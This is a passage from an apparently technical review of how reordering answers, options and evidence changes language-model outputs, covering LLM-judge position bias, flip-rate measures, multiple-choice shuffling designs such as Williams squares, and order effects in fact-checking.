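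In a third version, both options were absurd, so neither was right and the accuracy figures measure only bias. The researchers had arbitrarily marked one option as correct, and Llama chose it 64.8% of the time when it came first and 10.8% of the time when it came second.

Labruna and colleagues suggest that models fall back on position when the content gives them little to go on. Under the margin model, a judge could instead have the same position bias throughout, with large margins hiding it whenever the passage was present. Low flip rates on easy questions are therefore poor evidence that a judge is free of position bias.

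One of their results suggests that a judge's order bias can change with the task. When the models compared two answers to a general question, four of the five did better if the preferred answer came first. When they compared two replies in an online debate, all five did better if the more persuasive reply came second. Gemma's accuracy on the debates was 30.2% when the more persuasive reply came first and 82.3% when it came second. The researchers guess that models have learned from internet discussions that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a rebuttal.

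### Which flips point to a bad judge

If flips are mostly close calls, a judge that flips often might still be good. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this is often the case when the judge is used to rank many texts. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and sets the log-odds that one text beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. If the difference is 0.2, the expected result is about 1.2 times as likely as its reverse, so a reversal is unsurprising. If the difference is 3, the expected result is about 20 times as likely, and a reversal suggests that the judge has made a mistake.

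In the study, six small models compared texts that already had human rankings: 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest. Gemma-3-4B, the extreme case, was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Because the models judged each pair in both orders, most of Gemma's flips amounted to ties, and its consistent verdicts were enough to sort the texts roughly.

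Across the 12 combinations of model and text collection, overall consistency had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90. But using this refinement requires knowing which pairs are far apart, and Brocai and Becker used human ratings for that, so the order test is no longer label-free.

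Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a stronger link between flips and errors. For 13 judges, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, they compared the error rate on labelled benchmarks with how often a swap led to inconsistent verdicts. The correlations were 0.80 for the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. The rule that a judge's error rate is at least half its flip rate can't explain the LLMBar result, because the researchers counted flips and errors on different questions.

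The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the LLMBar comparison, Feng and colleagues counted flips on answers from six models of very different ability, so many pairs had a clear winner. Flips on such pairs are the kind that Brocai and Becker found informative. The 13 judges also ranged more widely in ability. When all the answers came from one model, inconsistency roughly tripled, from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5 Chat. Someone choosing between judges without an answer key should therefore count flips on pairs with an obvious winner, such as answers from a strong model and a much weaker one.

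### Predicting a flip from one order

If each judge's position bias were a fixed number b, one run would be enough to predict its flips. For a judge that favours the first position, moving A from first to second lowers A's log-odds by 2b, so the verdict flips exactly when A's log-odds in the first run are between 0 and 2b.

*Will the Judge Flip?* includes a test close to this one. Its baseline predicted flips from the log-odds of the judge's verdict, the chosen answer, the judge's stated confidence and the difference in length between the answers. The baseline's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen pair that flipped above a randomly chosen pair that didn't, was between 0.51 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a fixed position bias it should have done much better, so either the bias varies from pair to pair or the final log-odds don't measure m + b. Both are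 plausible, because these judges wrote a short piece of reasoning before each verdict and a new one after a swap.

The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They used the activations from just before the judge gave its verdict in the first order to predict whether the verdict would change in the second.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC, JudgeBench | Probe AUROC, MT-Bench |
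|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probe beat the baseline for all four judges, and it also worked on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons without further training. So the activations contain some information about whether a verdict will flip beyond what the baseline captures, although this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

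The method works only with access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide for closed models. The four judges are small, and the researchers left out pairs on which any of them failed to follow the required format, about a quarter of the MT-Bench comparisons. They also didn't test a rule for when to skip the second run, or measure how much computation it would save.

The probe also predicts flips, not mistakes, and the two are only loosely related for weak judges. In the example with f at 0.4 and s at 0.65, 39 of the 59 right verdicts are stable, but so are 21 of the 41 wrong ones. Even a perfect flip detector would have an AUROC of only 0.57 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

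### Accepting only low-risk verdicts

Measurements on JudgeBench are close to that estimate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, treated agreement between the two orders as a sign that a verdict was correct, and got AUROCs of 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-14B. On MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, with four judges from 2024, the AUROCs for agreement were higher, from 0.66 to 0.77. But the probability the judge assigned to its verdict in a single order did at least as well in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it requires running the judge only once instead of twice.

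Simple agreement gives the same result for a judge that assigns answer A a 55% chance in both orders and one that assigns it 95% in both. Badshah and colleagues instead average the judge's probabilities for answer A across the two orders. The verdict is whichever answer the average favours, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the average, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A judge that gives A 90% in one order and 20% in the other averages 55%, so a strong order effect shows up as uncertainty. This uncertainty score beat the single-order probability in all 12 combinations, though sometimes by as little as 0.001.

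Entropy can't separate the stable right verdict in the margin table from the stable wrong one, because their average probabilities for A, 84% and 16%, have the same entropy. *SCOPE* therefore needs labelled examples. The user sets a target, such as an error rate of 10% among accepted verdicts, and the method selects the loosest uncertainty threshold that meets it on the labelled set. At a 10% target, each accepted verdict that is right adds 0.1 points, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. A threshold that accepts 100 labelled verdicts therefore passes with nine errors and fails with ten. Requiring a total of 1 instead of 0 provides a safety margin, which makes the guarantee hold on average for new cases of the same kind.

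On the three main benchmarks, errors among accepted verdicts came to between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of verdicts accepted varied much more:

| Benchmark | Error rate with every verdict accepted | Share accepted at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22–27% | 25–54% |
| RewardBench | 12–24% | 59–98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20–25% | 43–58% |

On JudgeBench, where the two Qwen judges were right only about 60% of the time, the method accepted 2% of verdicts from the smaller judge and 11% from the larger. About 200 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. But the labels have to come from similar material. When the threshold was set on RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, error rates on the other two rose to 15–20%.

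When developers use several judges, keeping only stable verdicts also gives more weight to the judges that flip less often. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs, and one flips on 20 while the other flips on 80. Of the 100 stable verdicts, 80 come from the first judge, so its preferences dominate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes this effect in a panel that included Gemma and Qwen models. When pairs were shown in a single order, Gemma chose the first option about 88% of the time, and Qwen supplied many more of the stable pairs. The remaining pairs are also a biased sample, since they are the ones that were easy for these judges.

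### Errors that survive the swap

A panel of judges can agree on a wrong verdict, and counting votes then gives no warning. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, published in October, look for signs of trouble in such cases without using an answer key. Their method, SCUR, fits a larger version of the margin model to the judges' probabilities. The log-odds that judge j gives to the first candidate on item i, under condition c, are

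aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + random error

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge responds to that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean towards that candidate. A condition is a change such as swapping the answers or making the grading instructions stricter. Its effect has a part common to all judges, δ꜀, and a part specific to each judge, κⱼ꜀.

From this model, SCUR calculates three warning signs for each item:

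- how close the panel's shared preference is to even;
- how badly each judge's probability fits the prediction made from the other judges;
- how far the conditions would move the judges' probabilities.

It converts each sign to a percentile and combines the percentiles into a risk score. One very high percentile is enough to raise the score.

The natural comparison for SCUR is predictive entropy, the entropy of the panel's average probability. Across five benchmarks, SCUR had a mean AUROC of 0.702 for finding wrong majority verdicts, compared with 0.673 for predictive entropy. Among the half of items that each method rated safest, the error rate was 14.7% for SCUR and 17.4% for predictive entropy.

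In one Chatbot Arena item, every judge preferred A, while the human label was B. The first two warning signs were unremarkable, at the 65th and 48th percentiles, but sensitivity to the swap was at the top of the range, which raised the risk score to 0.967 out of 1. Chatbot Arena labels record a person's preference, so "wrong" here means the panel disagreed with that person.

That example doesn't show how much order sensitivity contributes in general, and Ba and colleagues report no test with that signal removed. Their benchmarks offer only indirect evidence. On HaluEval and MMLU, which had no swapped judgments, SCUR's AUROC beat predictive entropy's by less than 0.01. On Chatbot Arena, where the swap was the only change, the gain was 0.02. It was 0.03 on LLMBar and 0.08 on LLMEval², but there the researchers also varied the grading instructions, and each LLMEval² test had only 40 items. SCUR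 also used more data, because it estimates the panel's preference from every condition, while predictive entropy used only the original order.

SCUR calculates the sensitivity score by estimating the typical effect of a swap from other items, then working out how far an effect of that size would move the probabilities on the item being scored. It doesn't count flips, and an item's own unusual reaction to the swap affects its score only indirectly, through the estimate of the panel's preference. The researchers warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the judges share a bias.

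A shared or strongly held bias can make a judge more consistent. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested a tool that compiles a named expert's public work into a file for an AI agent to use. Four AI models read 112 pairs of answers, in both orders, and judged which answer sounded more like the expert. One answer in each pair came from an agent with the compiled file, and the other from an agent with either just a short instruction naming the expert or a profile that a model had written from memory. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 significantly preferred the answers based on the model's own impression of the expert, which Kassis calls a stereotype. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 showed no significant preference.

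The two judges that favoured the stereotype were also the two most consistent after a swap:

| Judge | Share of votes for the compiled file | Same verdict after swap, engineering tasks | Same verdict after swap, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 58% | 88% |
| Grok 4.6 | 41% | 72% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 47% | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51% | 54% | 79% |

The margin model would predict this. A judge with a firm idea of how an expert sounds has large margins, so its verdicts stay the same after the swap whether or not the idea is accurate. But this is an exploratory finding from four judges, and the pattern disappeared when the same judges compared the quality of the advice. In that comparison, GPT-5.6 was the most consistent judge or tied for most consistent. There was also no answer key for what the experts would have said, so the stereotyped answers may sometimes have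 been the better imitation.

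## Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question

Many standard exams for language models are multiple choice. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has nearly 14,000 questions from 57 subjects, and each question has four options labelled A to D. Because these exams have answer keys, researchers can measure how much reordering the options changes a model's score as well as how often it changes the model's verdict.

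### How far scores and rankings move

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the answer key to find the orders of options that helped and hurt the model most. On common-sense questions, GPT-4 scored 84% with the original order, 72% with the worst and 95% with the best. On abstract algebra, it scored 57% with the original order, 27% with the worst and 80% with the best. Across both models and all five sets, the gap between worst and best ranged from roughly 13 to 75 points.

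The worst-case score is the share of questions the model gets right in every order tried, and the best-case score is the share it gets right in at least one. The gap between them is therefore a kind of flip rate, the share of questions the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A model's score on a shuffled exam would vary much less than this gap, because no real exam picks the best or worst order for each question. For example, a model that always picked the first option would have a gap of 100 points, yet it would score about 25% on any four-option exam with the right answers spread evenly across the positions.

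Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, a different team from the one behind MT-Bench, tested 20 models. In one experiment they moved every right answer on MMLU to the same letter. The last column is the mean of the four scores before it:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
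| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 50.5% |

When every right answer is placed at A, Llama-30B beats GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it trails by 14 points in the original order. But each model's mean score across the answer positions is close to its original score. If an exam spreads its right answers evenly over the letters, a model that prefers one letter gains about as many points on some questions as it loses on others. The preference then barely changes the total score, even though it still determines many individual answers.

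Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the options of the whole exam twice. They counted the questions that each of ten open models got right both in the original order and after a shuffle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3% on this measure, so after a shuffle it missed about 6% of the questions it had originally got right. Falcon-40B-Instruct missed 27%. This measure can't exceed a model's original accuracy, because it only counts questions the model also got right in the original order. The models may therefore have scored just as well on the shuffled exams, although Gupta and colleagues call the drop a fall in accuracy. Only two versions of Mixtral-8x7B swapped places in the ranking, and they were 0.2 points apart both in original accuracy and on the new measure.

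The losses were larger on problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics, at 10% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 43% for Gemma-7B-Instruct. One possible reason is that MMLU lists more than 95% of its options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Guidelines for human exams recommend this because a jumbled list may make a question harder for weaker students. A flip on such a question still proves an error, since the order doesn't change which option is right, but part of the cause may be that the shuffled version is harder to read.

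The order of the options can matter more when there are more of them. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and moved the right answers through every position. Each model's accuracy varied by 4 to 13.5 points. Llama-3.1 405B led the 70B version by 70.5% to 69.5% with the right answers in one position, and by 75% to 63% with them in another.

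*SCORE* also reports a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both had a rate of 76%, although Llama-3.1 was 9.6 points more accurate. A consistency rate of 76% doesn't imply a flip rate of 24%. If a model gives the same answer in nine orders out of ten, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the consistency rate is 80%, but a flip rate over all ten orders counts the question as flipped.

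### A preference for a letter or for a place

When a model tends to pick the first option, it may be favouring the first place in the list or the letter A. An ordinary order test can't separate the two, because an option that moves to the top also becomes option A.

Zheng and colleagues separated them in two ways. They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom, and they removed the letters altogether. To measure the preference, they worked out how often the model was right when the right answer was at A, at B and so on, and took the standard deviation of those rates. A model with no preference would score about 0. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU:

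| Format | Spread between letters or places | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| Told to treat all options fairly | 6.1 | 66.3% |
| Told to reason step by step | 4.5 | 66.8% |

Shuffling broke the link between letter and place, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread between letters hardly changed. The spread almost vanished when the letters were removed, so the model was mostly favouring certain letters. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, however, still had a marked preference for certain places without letters.

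Removing the letters also changed how the models answered, which may explain part of the drop in the spread. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option in full. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the options, which usually lowered accuracy. They advise against removing the letters as a remedy.

A developer who only wants to remove the bias doesn't need to know which kind it is. PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' correction, treats the two kinds as one. It assumes that the log-probability of a letter is the sum of the model's bias toward that slot, its preference for the option there, and a constant. On a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, PriDe runs each question in K orders, so that each of the K options appears once in every slot. When each slot's log-probability is averaged over those orders, the options contribute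 equally to every slot, so any remaining difference between slots is the bias. PriDe then subtracts that bias on all the other questions, which need only one call each. With two options, this is the same as estimating position bias by halving the sum of the two scores.

PriDe's weakness is that it applies the same correction to every question. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (November 2026) found that on six-option questions, PriDe improved accuracy for five of seven open models, but by less than averaging over six orders did. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.8% with PriDe and to at least 74.1% with each kind of six-order averaging.

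### Recent models

The broadest measurements of recent models come from Paruchuri and colleagues, who tested 18 models in May 2026. They reordered five kinds of material: answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. The table gives the share of questions on which a model gave more than one answer over six orders:

| Model | Options | Evidence passages | Documents | Images | Text and images |
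|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% | 40% | 27% | 31% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% |
| Mean of 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between ability and flip rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest flip rate of the 18 models, but still flipped on 13.4% of questions on average. The figures in the last column are the least certain, because the models answered those questions in free text and another model decided whether the answers matched.

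Some of these flips would have happened without any reordering. When Paruchuri and colleagues repeated the same order on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0, the two Gemini models still flipped between a quarter and a half as often as when the order changed. When they reordered medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 10% of questions, compared with 3% on repeats, and Gemini 3 Flash flipped on 14%, compared with 10%. The study has no such control for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it isn't clear how much of those models' instability comes from order.

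More reasoning lowered the flip rate on some material. On medical questions with reordered evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate fell from 41% to 28% as its reasoning allowance rose from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens. With reordered options on MMLU-Pro, it stayed at 10% or 11% throughout. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they would flip. In a separate test on medical questions, all seven models were more confident than their flip rates justified, by 9 to 62 percentage points.

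Newer models also make mistakes that a single run can miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a prompt.

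That drop isn't evidence of an order effect. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family of four prompts as one question plus three variations in wording, objects or layout. It doesn't list reordering answer options as a variation, and the two example prompts that Kelly and colleagues print have no options to reorder. A change of layout might rearrange the objects in a picture, but a change of objects can also change the right answer, so the exam needs an answer key, whereas an order test does not. Some of the drop also comes from requiring all four answers in a family to be right. A model with a 97% chance of getting each prompt right, independently of the others, would get all four right 89% of the time.

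### Why rotating the list isn't enough

A tester usually can't try every order, so a common shortcut is to rotate the options, moving the first to the end of the list each time until every option has been in every position. With K options, this takes K calls. The tester can compare the K answers to see whether the choice changes, or average them to cancel the bias.

*Rotation Is Not Enough* shows that this shortcut completely misses one family of order effects, those that depend on the direction in which the options run around a circle. With three options, ABC and its rotations, BCA and CAB, all run from A to B to C and back to A. Rotating a list never changes this direction, so it can't produce the other three orders, CBA, BAC and ACB, which run the opposite way and can be reached by reversing the list.

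Suppose that a model gives option A a 50% chance on average over all six orders. In the middle column below, the chance depends on A's place in the list. In the right-hand column, it depends on the direction:

| Order | A's chance, if place matters | A's chance, if direction matters |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 60% | 60% |
| BCA | 40% | 60% |
| CAB | 50% | 60% |
| CBA | 40% | 40% |
| BAC | 50% | 40% |
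| ACB | 60% | 40% |

If place matters, the three rotations of ABC give 60%, 40% and 50%. The tester sees the disagreement, and the average is the correct 50%. If direction matters, all three rotations give 60%, so the average is 10 points too high and the tester sees no disagreement.

An effect like this can arise if A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A, a pattern the paper calls a precedence cycle. Each rotation of ABC contains two of these three favorable placements, while each reversed order contains only one.

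The example also illustrates a more general result about checking a model and correcting it with the same set of orders. All the variation that order causes either shows up as disagreement among the orders tried or remains as error in their average. With a random starting order, the two parts add up, on average, to the total:

variation over all orders = disagreement within the set + squared error left in the average

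When direction matters, every order is 10 points from the true average, so the total is 100 (in squared percentage points). Comparing the rotations reveals none of this, and averaging over them removes none of it. When place matters, the total is about 67, and the rotations reveal and remove all of it. An audit therefore misses the same error that averaging over the same orders fails to remove, so a developer who averages over rotations can't find the remaining error by checking whether the rotations disagree.

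Reversing the list can't reveal a preference for the middle position, because option B is in the middle of both ABC and CBA.

### Balanced sets of orders

A better set combines the strengths of rotation and reversal. For an even number of options, *Rotation Is Not Enough* recommends a design from 1949 known as a Williams square. With four options, one such set is

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

Each option appears once in each position. The third order is the reverse of the first, and the fourth is the reverse of the second, so effects of direction cancel. Each pair of options is also adjacent equally often, in case a neighbour makes an option look better or worse. The set takes four calls, the same as rotation. An odd number of options needs twice as many orders as there are options, because the tester has to include every rotation and its reverse. Three options therefore need all six possible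 orders.

The researchers compared several designs on six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, with six calls each. These are the results for three of their seven models:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order variation left in the average** | | | |
| Six random orders | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Three random orders and their reverses | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| Rotation | 13.5% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
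| Williams square | 5.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| **Flip rate of the averaged answer** | | | |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 13.8% | 28.1% |
| Williams square | 9.7% | 9.4% | 20.2% |
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| One order | 64.0% | 69.8% | 38.9% |
| Rotation | 68.9% | 75.6% | 47.6% |
| Williams square | 69.6% | 76.5% | 49.6% |

The flip rate here is the share of questions whose averaged answer changed when the researchers built the set of option orders from a different random starting order. On all seven models, the Williams square had a flip rate 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points lower than rotation.

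In practice, a rotation audit detected 86% to 95% of all order variation on these models, compared with 91% to 98% for a Williams audit. Using Williams orders instead of rotations improved accuracy by only 0.69 points on average. That was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance, and no single model showed a significant gain. Averaging over six rotations instead of using one order added 5 to 9 points for the three models in the table. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging over several orders, and the choice of orders adds a little stability. The models picked a letter without reasoning first, so the gains may be smaller for models that reason before answering.

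It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from cancelling precedence cycles. Rotation provably can't detect them, but a test of whether they made rotation do worse than reversed pairs on Qwen3.8-27B did not give a statistically significant result.

More stable answers weren't always more accurate. In a second experiment, models picked the best of four candidate answers. On the items where order made a difference, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate was 19.7% with the Williams square and 23.5% with rotation, but its accuracy was only 0.06 points higher with the Williams square. The experiment also suggests that when only two calls are possible, the second should use the reversed list. For all five judges, averages over a list and its reverse flipped less often than averages over a list and its next rotation (7.1% versus 10.5% for Gemma-4-31B).

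### How many calls to make

The number of orders a tester needs depends on whether the aim is to find flips or to get better answers. For finding flips, it also depends on how evenly the model's answers split across the orders. Suppose a model gives one answer in five orders and a different answer in the sixth. Testing two of the six orders, picked at random, reveals the flip a third of the time, and testing three reveals it half the time. If the answers split three to three, two orders reveal the flip 60% of the time and three reveal it 90%.

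For the two Gemini models on text, Paruchuri and colleagues found that testing two orders revealed between 47% and 80% of the flips that appeared across six orders, depending on the dataset.

For better answers, a few orders were enough. The table gives average accuracy over 26 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 62.9% |
| Answer only if two orders agree | 2 | 64.8% of the questions answered |
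| Majority of three orders | 3 | 64.8% |
| Majority of six orders | 6 | 64.0% |
| Best order, chosen with the answer key | 6 | 67.4% |

The two-call method left about a fifth of the questions unanswered, for a person or a stronger model to handle. Using six orders did no better than using three. Even a perfect choice of order would have added only 4.5 points, so most of these models' mistakes did not depend on the order.

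A fixed number of calls also wastes money on easy cases. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues at Spotify (2025) let the number vary. Three unnamed models compared pairs of documents or chatbot answers. The baseline was a majority vote over 24 calls, 12 in each order. The adaptive method starts with one call in each order and stops if the verdicts agree. If they conflict, it repeats both orders until one option is ahead or it reaches 24 calls.

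The method depends on the judge giving the same verdict on all 12 repeats in at least one of the two orders, which it did for all but between 0.7% and 6.3% of pairs. The margin model would predict this, because the judge's preference and its position bias reinforce each other in one order and conflict in the other. A tie therefore tends to break when the judge's verdict varies in the order where they conflict, and it breaks towards the option that the judge prefers on content. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.4 in favour of A, the tie would break towards A about twice as often as towards B.

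On average the method needed 4.6 calls instead of 24 (81% fewer) and matched the accuracy of the full vote. A second version stops sooner on pairs that seem likely to stay tied, based on the model's stated confidence. It needed about three calls (87% fewer) and was slightly less accurate. Both versions were clearly more accurate than running each order once. They work only if the judge's output has some randomness, because a fully deterministic judge whose verdict flips with the order would stay tied through all 24 calls.

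Vardasbi and colleagues also found that the direction of the bias changes from pair to pair, even within one dataset. On one set of chatbot answers, the first model leaned towards the first answer on 30% of pairs and towards the second on 33%, and was fully consistent on 37%. Its average position bias over the whole set would look close to zero. A correction like PriDe, which subtracts one average preference from every question, would therefore subtract almost nothing, even though order affected nearly two thirds of the pairs.

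## Fact-checking: reordered evidence, repeated answers and reworded claims

An automated fact-checker usually searches for passages about a claim and then asks a model judge whether they support it. The passages have to go into the prompt in some order. If that order carries no information, a tester can shuffle the passages and check whether the verdict changes, as with the options of a multiple-choice question.

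### Why the order of evidence shouldn't matter

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds that a claim is true. A Bayesian multiplies the starting odds once for each piece of evidence, by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds start even and three passages have multipliers of 4, ½ and 3, the final odds are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Taking the passages in another order would change the intermediate odds but not the final ones.

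The order of the passages shouldn't change the verdict even if the passages aren't independent. If two of them copy the same press release, whichever comes second adds nothing, so a Bayesian who knows about the copying reaches the same conclusion in both orders. Order should matter only if it is informative, for example because a search engine lists the most reliable source first.

Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order of the same observations is equally probable. For example, when a coin has an unknown bias, tossing two heads and then a tail is as probable as tossing a tail and then two heads. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, anyone who treats data as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learning about some hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. A model's predictions are therefore not Bayesian if they depend on the order of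 exchangeable data.

### Testing whether a model reasons like a Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability that doesn't involve any reordering. Their example is a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients, 50 of whom already have results. Suppose a language model reads those results and gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. Now let the model invent results for patients 51 to 99 before it predicts patient 100. In a single run the prediction may go up or down, but averaged over many runs it must still be 60%, because the invented results contain no new information. This is the martingale property:

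P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Here n is the number of results the model has read, and k is how far ahead it predicts. Exchangeable predictions always have this property, so a model without it is not treating the data as exchangeable, though having it does not rule out other failures.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 on artificial data. After reading 50 coin tosses and generating 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. After 100 generated tosses, more of them were outside it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian, but they used simple data and models that are now old, so we can't infer much from their results about how large the problem is in fact-checking.

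Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result but argue that it matters less than it seems to. A model can depend on order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. They score predictions by log loss, which is the logarithm of one divided by the probability the model gave to what happened. Measured as the excess over a Bayesian's loss, and averaged over orders,

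loss from using one order = loss from using the averaged prediction + cost of not averaging

and the last term is never negative. Suppose a Bayesian would give a claim an 80% chance, while a model gives it 90% in one order and 70% in the other. The averaged prediction is perfect, and using a single order costs about 0.05 bits on average. On sequences of 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.020 bits per prediction compared with a Bayesian, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011.

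A good average is little help to someone who runs a fact-checker once. In the example, one user would see 90% and another 70% for the same claim and evidence. Averaging also corrects only the errors that come from order. In a test on 1,200 MMLU questions, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B eight worked examples in 16 random orders. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and the model was wrong in every order on 319 of them. An order test could catch these 319 errors only where the model switched between wrong answers.

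### More evidence, more spread

In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) measured order effects on 3,059 yes-or-no items built from fact-checking and question-answering benchmarks. Each item came with 3 to 60 short chunks of evidence, some relevant and some not. Two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, judged every item with its chunks in 16 different orders. The researchers recorded the probability of a "yes" for each order. They then calculated the spread, which is the average distance between the probability in one order and the mean over all 16.

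The spread grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of chunks. The paper derives this pattern from an assumption about how quickly position stops mattering. Suppose that moving a chunk from first place to second changes the model's log-odds by at most C, moving it from second to third changes them by at most C/2, and so on. The total change is then at most C × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), and the sum in parentheses grows like a logarithm. That sum is 1.5 for 3 chunks and about 4.7 for 60, so twenty times as many chunks allow only about three times the spread. This is an upper limit, and the curve would be different if position effects faded faster or more slowly.

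Part of the measured growth comes from the shuffling method. The researchers divided each list into six bands and shuffled only within them. With six chunks or fewer, each band holds at most one chunk, so nothing moves and the spread is zero. With 60 chunks, each band holds ten, so each chunk has more room to move. In a check with GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers shuffled the entire list and the spread still grew, though only about 60% as fast, which suggests that the shuffling method doesn't explain all of the growth.

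The size of the effect in the two small models is unclear. The published slope for Qwen2-7B is 0.377, which implies, if the logarithms are natural, that the spread rose by 1.13 between 3 and 60 chunks. But the average distance of a probability from its mean can't exceed 0.5, so the units must differ from those stated. The slopes for larger models are plausible and much smaller, implying a rise of 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini, 1.4 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

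Larger models may still be sensitive to position, but large margins may hide the effect. In log-odds, the spread for Llama-3.3-70B rose by about 0.73 over the same range. A shift of that size raises a probability from 50% to 67%, but from 98% only to 99%.

### A gate that needs the answer

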